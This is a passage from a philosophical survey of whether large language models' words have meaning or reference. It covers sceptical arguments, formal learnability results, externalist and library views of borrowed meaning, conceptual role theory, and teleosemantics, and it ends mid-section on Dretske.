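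Their case for the second premise rests on how models work. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, selects strings of characters by how often they occur, not by whether they have meaning. The token "bat" gets the same vector for the animal as for the sports equipment. Networks of the same type can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors indicates that the data are language. If training teaches only prediction, any beliefs a model acquired would be about tokens. Sita, asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, remembers which train goes there and then puts it into words, whereas the model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

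Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The model's layers revise the initial vector for "bat", so it soon differs between a passage about caves and one about cricket. The same kind of network can process proteins, but this shows little, since nerve cells for sight and for hearing also send the same kind of electrical pulse. Post-training optimises a model for more than prediction, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat human feedback as further training of the same kind. They can still reasonably demand that something in the model play the part that Sita's concept plays in her. A vector that changes with context might play that part, or it might only reflect which words are nearby, and a description of the machinery does not settle which.

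The first premise is disputed too. Some philosophers hold that a word's history can determine what it refers to without any such intention in the user. Others hold that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. On this view, a system means "and" by "and" if it is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer A, and likewise B, from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical AND gate follows the same pattern, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood, so the pattern is conjunction only if the things it joins already have content. This reply helps them only if a model's other words have no content, which their earlier arguments were meant to show.

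Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why chatbots seem to make sense by comparing them to an ant that happens to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail by pretending that a speaker of English wrote it, and on their account readers treat a chatbot's output the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning and allow that people can gain knowledge from it. The pretence explains why a reader finds a sentence in the marks, but it would not explain how the ant could go on to answer one question after another correctly.

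### Statistics and borrowed meaning

According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Titus argued in 2024 that sensitivity to statistical properties, such as which words occur together, explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. If so, there is no reason to credit the models with a grasp of meaning.

This conclusion follows only if the statistical explanation leaves nothing for meaning to explain. Two explanations of one process can both be good. The voltages in a pocket calculator explain why it displays 12, and so does the fact that it is adding 7 and 5. The statistics of text also depend partly on facts about the world, such as the fact that kettles on stoves get hot. A model might predict "hot" by counting neighbouring words, or by using an internal state that tracks whether the kettle in the story has been heated. Both processes exploit statistics,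 but an explanation of the second would be incomplete if it left out the kettle.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, offers another version of the sceptical view, arguing that the models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solving it. The paper compares two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the human route, the person consults and interprets texts, and also has direct experience of the world. On the machine route, which includes no such experience, the question becomes tokens, the model produces more tokens, and a person interprets the result. The model succeeds through what the paper calls "epistemic parasitism", meaning that it uses text whose authors had already connected their words to things through perception, action and giving reasons to one another.

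It also gives a formal criterion of success. For a situation h in which someone asks a question, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) the set that a reader draws from the model's output. The model is reliable in that situation if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that the model adds no claim of its own. Air Canada's chatbot failed when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. The paper holds that such failures are inevitable because the model has no grounding.

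The diagram of the two routes illustrates this view but cannot establish it, since whoever draws the diagram decides where to put experience. The paper itself lists reading among the ways a person can connect "Paris" to the city. Someone who has never been to France relies on writers who have, and if that is enough for her, the model must lack something other than a first-hand connection. The paper proposes experience and being answerable for what one says. It therefore denies that cameras or a robot's sensors would provide grounding, because they deliver only representations. But eyes also deliver signals rather than objects, so the objection applies to people too unless conscious experience makes the difference. Invented policies do not show that a system has no grounding either, since people whose words are grounded also get refund policies wrong.

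### What a learner could recover from text

These arguments rely heavily on imagined cases and on descriptions of how models work. Another approach is to prove, from stated assumptions, what a learner could or could not get from text.

It grew out of a further example of Bender and Koller's, a system that has to learn what programs do from their code alone. Critics replied that code contains clues. Programmers write tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which claim that two expressions have the same value, and they mostly write tests that they expect to pass. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such assertions could take a learner. They gave it more help than any text provides, in the form of an "oracle" that answers every question about whether two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a context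 κ:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in context κ. For each expression, the learner may ask the oracle finitely many questions and must then produce a representation of the expression. The learner succeeds if a second program, which cannot consult the oracle, can determine from these representations whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

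Merrill and colleagues proved that this is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checking whether each has the same value as "2+2". It stops at the first that does, perhaps "4", and uses that string's position in the order as the representation. The search must end because the list includes "2+2" itself. Two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

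Some expressions also change value with context, such as variable names in programs and pronouns in ordinary languages. For this case, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small languages, based on Python, in which no learner can succeed. Each language has a fixed M, which is either a whole number or infinity, and a function that checks whether a number n is smaller than M. If M is infinite, the function always returns True. If M is a million, it returns True only when n is below a million. After any finite number of questions, the learner has tried values of n only up to some limit, so it cannot tell an infinite M from a finite M beyond that limit.

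The negative result is only limited evidence about learning from text, because a person who could run these programs, but could not look up M, would also be able to try only finitely many values of n. She would lack evidence, not contact with what the programs do. The standard is also exact, so a learner who was right for every n up to a trillion would still fail. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) instead uses a graded standard, under which a learner succeeds if it recovers the meaning to within a margin of error. It derives limits on how much a representation of text can reveal about what speakers mean in context, and researchers can check such limits against data.

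The successful learner's representations show that "2+2" and "4" have the same value, but not what that value is. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the learner has relational grounding but not referential grounding.

Other work concerns entailment, the relation between two sentences when the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a model's probabilities can reveal which sentences entail which, on two assumptions. The model must have learned the probabilities of texts perfectly, and the texts must come from speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, and so say what is informative and avoid what is redundant. Such a speaker, having said "I have two cats", might add "One is orange" but would hardly add "I have a cat". The test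 for whether sentence x entails sentence y is:

score(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The sign $ marks the end of a text, so p(x$) is the probability that the speaker says x and stops. The score compares how readily y follows x, measured by the first two terms, with how readily y follows itself, measured by the other two. A score near zero means that y is as redundant after x as after itself, and hence that x entails y.

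Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using collections of sentence pairs already labelled for entailment. The scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly, and on the general collections they did so more accurately for models that predicted text better. The theory predicts that entailed sentences will be less probable, because speakers rarely add what they have already implied, but the models gave them a higher probability than other sentences. The predicted direction held only for some special constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

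The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In books, news reports, reviews and other texts, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. By their estimate, speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such sentences hundreds of times less often. Real writers don't behave as the proof assumes, so it doesn't explain why the reversed test works. The experiment is still evidence that next-token prediction makes models sensitive to a relation that depends on meaning. It is a weaker response to Bender and Koller, because entailment is a relation between sentences. A system could register that "The kettle is boiling" entails "The kettle is hot" without connecting either sentence to an actual kettle.

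### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

Some sceptical arguments infer from a model's training objective that the model does nothing beyond it, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, but it has produced eyes that see. Similarly, a network may learn to predict text by means that nobody specified. Millière and Buckner give the examples of translation and solving mathematical problems, which a model can learn to do even though it was trained only to predict text.

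They are equally wary of the opposite mistake, inferring from a good performance that the model has the ability it appears to have. The test questions may have been in the training data, or superficial clues may have given away the answers, and some models that do well on a task fail when someone rewords it. Wholesale memorisation does not explain good performance well either, because models can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that is not in their training data.

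Some arguments from the way a system was trained are sound. Mathematicians can prove, for example, that networks of a certain design cannot solve certain problems unless someone changes the design or the way the network is run. Bender and Koller's central argument has this form. They argue that text lacks the information any learner would need, not that a model cannot mean anything because it only predicts. If that were true, no ingenuity in the learner would help. But the premise is doubtful, because what people write depends on what they want and on how things are, and so carries at least indirect evidence of both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do reason faultily from the training task when they argue that a model trained to predict tokens could have beliefs only about tokens.

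A sceptic who gives up that step can no longer use the formula for the loss to rule out states about kettles, but can still ask what would make a state be about kettles. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, training on them would produce the same weights. Whatever makes a model's state about kettles must then lie partly outside the weights, perhaps in the history of the words or of the state itself. Many philosophers also hold that what a speaker's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, so this alone does not distinguish models from people.

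The sceptic can also still object that a chatbot lacks intentions, even if it has an internal state about the kettle that leads it to write that the kettle is hot. Such a state would answer Harnad's question, but having it is not the same as trying to warn someone.

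## The view that models borrow meaning from human language

Several philosophers think a language model's words can refer to things the model has had no contact with, because people had already connected the words to those things. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" have likewise had no contact with him. They picked up the name from other people, and it still refers to him. Other defenders of the models focus on relations among concepts. They hold that a system that has learned how "kettle" relates to "boil", "heat" and "tea" has learned much of what the word means. Neither view requires a model to have a body, or internal states that some process selected for keeping track of the world.

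### How a name can refer without the speaker's knowledge

Philosophers once commonly held that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against this in the 1970s, and their view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain it with a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's only description, Luke would be saying something true about Gödel when he repeats the sentence. In fact he says something false about Peano.

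Kripke's explanation is historical. People gave Peano his name, in what Kripke called a baptism. Others learned the name from them and passed it on, and this chain of uses connects Luke to Peano. Luke doesn't need to know anything about the chain, and he even wrongly believes that it leads back to the person who discovered the proof.

Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids that people had used it for.

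Putnam also pointed out that speakers defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches even though nothing in her own mind distinguishes them from elms.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a model trained on the sentence that Luke read. They ask whether the model's output, when it writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, is like a text message from Luke or like an ant's accidental trail in the sand. They answer the sceptic's point that form does not determine reference by arguing that the training texts are forms with a history, and that a history can settle what a word refers to even for a user who has no access to it. Whether the model refers to Peano then depends on whether it belongs to a speech community whose use of "Peano" goes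 back to him. They don't claim to have proved that it does, but they note that chatbots use language in ordinary ways and so seem more like Luke than the ant.

Their final example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages, such as "Get me out of here!" and the one about Peano. Most people would probably say that he has joined the speech community and can refer to Peano. The case is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things despite being isolated from them. But Izzy also has a mind and wants to get out, so the case is weaker evidence about a system that may want nothing.

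### Does passing on a name require an intention?

In Kripke's account, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she learned it from. A man who likes the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his cat doesn't meet this condition, so he starts a new chain even though he got the name from people who used it for the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs mean nothing because the model lacks the right intentions. Since Kripke's account also requires an intention, they can agree with much of externalism. In their example, Luke can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him.

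Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but argue that it must be very modest. The intention cannot be to refer to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, because that person is Gödel. It also cannot require thinking about speech communities, since small children use names successfully without such thoughts. That leaves an implicit intention to use a word as others use it. They leave open whether a model can have this intention, and warn against demanding more of models than of children.

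Others argue that models can refer without the intention. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's design can replace it. Kripke's condition was meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and developers build models to reproduce the patterns in their training texts. Jessica Pepp goes further in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). According to Millière and Buckner, she holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference without any intention, and appeals to children's use of language and to cases where people refer involuntarily. For example, someone who mutters a name in her sleep seems to name somebody without intending to.

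Emma Borg takes a more cautious position, as Millière and Buckner describe it. She argues that a model's sentences have their usual content in English because the model's use of words depends on the linguistic community's use. On her view, the community supplies the standing meaning of "The kettle is hot", so the chatbot doesn't have to. But she denies that the model has original intentionality, which she thinks agency and conscious understanding require.

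Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that the outputs can be true or false but rejects his explanation. He argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, someone who counts how often "and" appears in philosophy books gets data from Kant, but what Kant meant does not affect the count. Wheeler supports this partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works. This is weak evidence because such accounts repeat published descriptions and are not based on inspection of the model's internal workings, as ChatGPT's replies to Wheeler also stated.

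The chain may be unbroken even if Wheeler describes training correctly. A photocopier responds to ink, not to names, but a photocopied page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this example to argue that reference depends on which features of the original the process preserves, whatever it responds to at the lowest level. But a photocopier keeps each word in its place, while training turns trillions of words into a set of weights. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, says that a causal theory must explain why the connection to things is not lost on the way from perceivers to speakers, texts and finally statistical training; calling the whole sequence a chain does not explain this.

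Wheeler himself thinks the designers' intentions give a model's outputs their meaning. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account that receives automatic messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message is about one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a true sentence because its makers built it to. Wheeler thinks models are similar, because their designers built them to produce true and relevant sentences. He connects this with Ruth Millikan's idea that a thing can have a function it is supposed to perform.

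Thermostats and bank messages, however, depend on links that people deliberately set up, between the display and a sensor or between the name and an account, whereas no designer linked the name "Peano" to Peano. Wheeler suggests that a model treats names rather like detailed descriptions, but this brings back the problem that Luke illustrates. On this view, if a model's only description of Peano were the false one, its use of "Peano" would refer to Gödel.

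### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. Its obvious difficulty is that models also write sentences nobody has written before.

To deal with this, they distinguish basic from derivative meaning. A biographer who writes "Shakespeare" produces a word with basic reference. By their definition, only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can do this. The same word in a later printing has derivative reference because it has the right causal connection to the original. This would be true even if the copy were made by accident, when a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier. Derivative meaning is thus a kind of derived meaning that comes from copying and does not depend on anyone reading the copy.

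A new sentence needs more than copied words to be meaningful. Suppose a program copies single words at random from a large collection of text. Each copy of "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, but if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words are together only by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string as a whole means nothing. Another program starts with a meaningful instance of that sentence and replaces the name with a random one. Its output, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is new, false and meaningful, because the program has preserved the structure of the original.

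For language models, they propose intelligibility as the preserved feature. Grammar would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Models trained on intelligible text almost always write intelligible text, and would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish. A model's sentence can therefore inherit both the meanings of its words and whatever binds them into a sentence.

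This explains how new text could have meaning without attributing a mind to the model, but the explanation depends heavily on the word "intelligible", which Lederman and Mahowald do not analyze. A model might produce intelligible sentences by imitating their surface form, or by keeping track of the situation they describe. The library comparison fits the first case better.

### Names for things a model has just invented

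Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have defended. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" was on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the model could not have copied the reference.

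In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this and worked out what would follow if they could, but did not test how reliably they do it.

If the new names refer only derivatively, some person's attitudes must lie behind them. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

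- The people who gave feedback in post-training. But base models also seem to write meaningful text, and might do the same tasks.
- The model's creators. But if one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built an identical one as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. This objection also applies to Wheeler.
- The user, who may intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a random process might produce the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
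- The reader. They find this the most promising candidate, but a reader could equally well understand letters that the wind had made in the sand, which mean nothing.

They suggest a simpler explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. To support this, they draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Without claiming that interpretationism is true, they argue that anyone who thinks it might be should become more confident that models have intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp prefers an explanation based on a more primitive ability to have an object in mind, which would come before language and fall short of a full intention.

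A defender of the library view could reply that the new name, "Marion Starlight", might just be short for a description made up of other phrases in the text, such as "Committee of Public Safety", whose meaning is derivative in the ordinary way. In the example, the user's instructions make the name short for that description. When the prompt is random, nobody does this, but the defender can then deny that the name refers to anyone, since only an intuition supports the claim that it does. The interpretationist answer weakens the library view more, because a system that intends a name to stand for someone is no longer much like a library.

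### Meaning as a place among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning comes mainly from how it relates to other concepts. The concept of a postage stamp, for example, is related to payment, letters and delivery. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, people would recognise them as stamps although they had never thought of such things before. Piantadosi and Hill infer that the things "postage stamp" refers to do not determine its meaning. Physics offers another example. Few people could say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can understand *f = ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration to one another.

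Piantadosi and Hill argue that a learner could discover such relations from text because people's concepts helped to produce the text. Similarly, physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces those movements. Whether a given model has learned the relations then depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, and add that "possessing the appropriate relationships allows you to determine the reference".

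A small example shows what is wrong with that last claim if the relationships hold only among words. Take a learner who knows the words "north", "east", "south" and "west" only through two relations, "is the next direction clockwise of" and "is opposite". The learner knows that east is clockwise of north, that south is opposite north, and so on. Now compare the usual reading of the four words with one that rotates everything by 90 degrees:

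| Word | Usual reading | Rotated reading |
|---|---|---|
| "north" | north | east |
| "east" | east | south |
| "south" | south | west |
| "west" | west | north |

On the rotated reading, "East is clockwise of north" means that south is clockwise of east, and "South is opposite north" means that west is opposite east. Both are true. Every other true statement the learner can make using these two relations also stays true under this rotation, and under rotations of 180 and 270 degrees. The relations therefore fit the original reading and the three rotated ones equally well, and cannot determine which word names north.

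The natural reply is that real languages are much richer. English speakers say that the sun rises in the east, and on the rotated reading this means that it rises in the south, which is false. Facts about polar bears, prevailing winds and the position of France relative to Spain also rule out the rotation. With enough such facts, the pattern of relations may have no symmetry left, so that no two words could exchange places without changing it. A model trained on trillions of words learns a pattern more like this than like that of the compass directions alone.

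The reply works only if "sun" and "rises" already have their usual meanings, but the learner has to get those meanings from relations among words too. Putnam showed that we can always offset a change in what the names refer to by changing what the relation words stand for. Suppose "east" names south, as in the table, and "rises in" means "rises one step anticlockwise of". One step anticlockwise of south is east, where the sun does rise, so "The sun rises in the east" is true again.

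The method is general. Let *r(a)* be the thing that a name *a* usually refers to, and let π be any rule that exchanges things one for one, as the rotation does. Give each name the new referent π(*r(a)*), and replace each relation *R* with a relation *R\** defined by

*R\**(π(*x*), π(*y*)) if and only if *R*(*x*, *y*)

Then *R\** holds between the new referents of two names exactly when *R* held between the old ones. If one reinterprets every predicate in the language this way, every sentence keeps its truth value even though the names refer to different things. Adding more sentences does not settle what the names refer to, because the same method reinterprets those sentences too. Putnam's method doesn't depend on symmetry, so it still works when a pattern loses its symmetries and becomes harder to map onto itself.

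The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related objection in 1928. Any collection with the right number of members can take on any pattern if one is free to choose the relations. For example, a kettle, a teapot, a cup and a spoon can take on the pattern of the four compass directions. We can define "next" so that it runs from kettle to teapot to cup to spoon and back to kettle, and "opposite" to mean two steps apart. The words "north", "east", "south" and "west" then fit these objects as well as they fit the directions, so the relations among the words don't even show that they name directions.

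Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that nobody is free to choose the relations in a language model, because a standard measure of the angle between vectors fixes how close two words are. He adds that a model of the world, by definition, consists of interpretable relations, such as distance in space or time. The first point fixes the relations among the model's vectors, but Newman's objection concerns the freedom to choose relations among the things the vectors represent. The second point does restrict that choice, so a match between a model and a map is a substantial discovery, not a trivial one. But something other than the pattern must then explain why ordinary distance counts and an invented kitchen relation doesn't. If the explanation is that people find distance easier to interpret, the model's meaning is derived from human interpretation.

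A single connection to the world would be enough to fix what the four compass words refer to. If someone stands beside the learner, faces north and says "north", the learner can work out the other three words from their relations. In work by Patel and Pavlick that Piantadosi and Hill cite, a few examples connected to the world let models align what they had learned from text with the real structure. Millière and Buckner note that Ned Block, whose version of conceptual role theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, required a concept's role to connect perception with behaviour. A person who sees a compass needle, for example, may use her concept of north to decide which way to steer. A model that only reads and writes text has no such connection of its own, but the history of the word "north" might supply one if the externalists are right. Conceptual role can therefore explain a great deal about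 what a model has learned, but it cannot explain reference on its own.

### Which combinations have defenders

Søgaard sorts the positions in the debate by asking whether models grasp relations among expressions, which he calls inferential semantics, and whether their words refer. If the words do refer, he asks whether that is due to internal structure, to outside causes such as the training data, or to outside causes that only chatbots have. He finds defenders for five of the sixteen logically possible combinations and adds a sixth.

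| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference from internal structure | Reference from outside causes | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | Yes | No | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Structure | Yes | Yes | No | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| History | Yes | No | Yes | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch; Lederman and Mahowald |
| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only after human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
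| Structure and history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Søgaard, in 2025 |

Søgaard objects to the chatbots-only position with a case in which feedback training leaves a model's weights unchanged because the model was already good enough. The chatbot's words would then refer and the base model's would not, even though their weights were identical, which he finds absurd. But people on Earth and Twin Earth could also be alike in every respect relevant to what they believe and still refer to different liquids. Anyone who lets outside causes fix reference, as Søgaard does in his own combined position, has to accept such cases.

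His objection to relying on history alone is more effective. A model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same causal connection to its training texts as a good model. Lederman and Mahowald can exclude such a model because it would not write intelligible text, but this adds a requirement about what the model has learned. In Søgaard's combined account, names depend mainly on history and colour words mainly on structure. The compass example suggests that history and structure work together more closely, with history fixing the meanings of a few words and the relations between words extending meaning to others.

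### What a borrowed meaning leaves out

Søgaard counts a system as having semantics if its words have content, its internal states have content or it understands words. The externalist argument supports only the first of these. Mandelkern and Linzen say they do not address whether the model itself refers to anything, and Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier produces words that refer, although the photocopier itself refers to nothing. In a talk called *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Words get one kind from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and the other from the language, whoever uses them. Human speech has both, and she argues that a model's output has only the second.

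The view that models borrow meaning from human language concedes a lot to the sceptic. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about the kettle on her counter, and it replies that the kettle is hot. The history of the word "kettle" may explain why the chatbot's word applies to kettles, but not why "the kettle" in this reply is the one on her counter. In human conversation, the speaker's intention often settles which object is meant. Here the woman's question may settle it instead, so that she supplies part of the meaning of the answer. If her kettle is cold, the sentence is false. Whether the chatbot has also made a mistake, as a friend who told her the same thing would have, depends on the chatbot and not on the history of English.

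## Teleosemantics: meaning from what a state was selected to do

A frog that snaps at a pellet seems to have made a mistake, but a simple causal theory cannot count it as one because of the disjunction problem. In teleosemantics, the meaning of the neural state that makes frogs snap depends on why they have it. They have it because it helped their ancestors catch food, so snapping at a pellet, which is not food, counts as a mistake.

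Ruth Millikan and David Papineau founded teleosemantics in the mid-1980s. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, its aim is to show how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world as a matter of objective fact.

### Selected functions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a sound. A trait's selected function is the effect that led evolution, learning or a similar process to keep it.

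Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that a diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function, just as a broken can opener is still for opening cans. She thinks that definitions based on what a thing can do now fail to account for this. They may also find functions where there is no purpose. Clouds make the rain that fills the rivers, but that is not what clouds are for. Roughly, on her own definition, a thing has the function F if one of these conditions holds:

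- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of a device that has the function F and normally does F by making things of this kind. Millikan calls this a derived function.

Something entirely new can have a derived function. An octopus on an unusual patch of seabed may form a skin pattern that no octopus has had before. The mechanism that makes such patterns has the function of hiding octopuses, so the new pattern has the derived function of hiding this octopus on this patch of seabed.

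A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Papineau notes in *Teleosemantics* (2016), but fertilising eggs is still their function. A trait can also lose a function. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that natural selection once favoured for flight, so some theorists consider only recent selection when they assign functions.

A function sets a standard, since a heart can do what it is supposed to do or fail to do it. The owners of Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine set its standard, while a heart's standard comes from the history of hearts, which would be the same if nobody had ever studied them. "Supposed to" describes this history and imposes no duty on anyone, so *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) calls the norms of function descriptive rather than prescriptive.

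### Producers and consumers

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear a leopard call they run into the trees, when they hear an eagle call they look up, and when they hear a snake call they look down. In Millikan's model, a producer makes a sign and a consumer acts on it. Here both are whole monkeys. Papineau puts the rule for content in general terms. Suppose a consumer responds to a sign R with behaviour B, and its function is to achieve some end E. Then

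R represents C, where C is the condition that ensures that B brings about E

For the eagle call, B is looking up and E is survival. Looking up helps a monkey survive when there is an eagle, so the call means that there is an eagle.

Under this rule, the call's meaning does not depend on what prompts it. Papineau supposes that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes, because a false alarm only makes monkeys look up, while a missed eagle may kill one. The call would still mean "eagle", since looking up at clouds has never benefited a monkey. A theory that assigned meaning by the most frequent cause would get this wrong.

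Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. The frog's visual system produces a neural state, and the mechanism that shoots out the frog's tongue consumes that state. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and it fed the frog's ancestors when there was food where the tongue went. On Millikan's account, the state therefore represents frog food at that place and time, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. Gravity and oxygen were also necessary for those successes. The usual reason for leaving them out of the content is that they are present whether or not the frog is in that state.

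Signs often belong to a system. A honeybee's dance varies in length and direction, and the bees that follow it fly a corresponding distance and direction in search of nectar. They succeed because a rule pairs each possible dance with a place, so a dance can indicate a place that no bee has danced about before.

Papineau argues that the model also avoids a regress. If a sentence gets its meaning from a thought, and that thought gets its meaning from a further thought that interprets it, the chain never reaches an original source of meaning. A consumer interprets a sign only in the sense of acting on it, which doesn't require a further thought, so the sign can have original meaning.

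Goals get their content in a related way. The producer of a descriptive sign has the job of matching the sign to the world, whereas *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that the consumer of a directive sign has the job of making the world match the sign. Papineau says the function of a monkey's thirst is to get water into its body, which it can do even if a faulty stomach makes the water useless. Suppose the monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and drinks from a pool on the way. Its thirst has fulfilled its function, but its belief about the stream was false, because the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

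### The magnetic bacterium

Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. These align the cell with the Earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle, and the cell swims down to sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held in the right place can make the cell swim up instead, into water with enough oxygen to kill it.

Fred Dretske discussed this case in 1986 while looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and doubted that he had found it. The pull of the bacterium's internal magnets carries information about the direction of magnetic north, and thereby about the direction of oxygen-free water. If the pull represents the direction of the water, the bar magnet causes an error. If it represents the direction of local magnetic north, there is no error, because the bar magnet has changed that direction and the bacterium is just unlucky.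 Selection favoured magnets that indicated both, since they indicated the direction of the water by indicating north.

Millikan's model leads to a definite answer:

1. The producer is the set of magnets, and the sign is the direction in which they pull.
2. The consumer is whatever drives the cell in that direction.
3. Its function is to get the cell to oxygen-free water.
4. It succeeded in the past because there was oxygen-free water in that direction.
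5. So the pull represents oxygen-free water in that direction, and near the bar magnet it is false.

*Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007) quotes a passage in which Millikan says the consumer only needs the magnetic pull to be towards oxygen-free water at the time. Magnetism explains how the sign came to be right, but not why being right was useful, since a cell that found the same water another way would have done just as well.

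Tyler Burge thinks that theories like this one find representation in far too many places, including plants and bacteria, where it explains nothing. Magnetism and chemistry do seem to account for everything this bacterium does. Some teleosemanticists accept that representation is very common and argue that it does explain something. Others add requirements. Peter Schulte, for example, restricts sensory representation to systems with constancy mechanisms, such as those that let an animal see an object as the same size at different distances. Millikan herself doesn't hold that bacteria think, and lists several differences between human beliefs and simpler representations. The bacterium illustrates well how a standard of correctness could arise without an interpreter, but it is weak evidence that everything that meets such a standard has meaning in any richer sense.

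### Dretske, Neander and Shea

Dretske started from information. In his terms, a state R indicates a condition C only if C actually holds and, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

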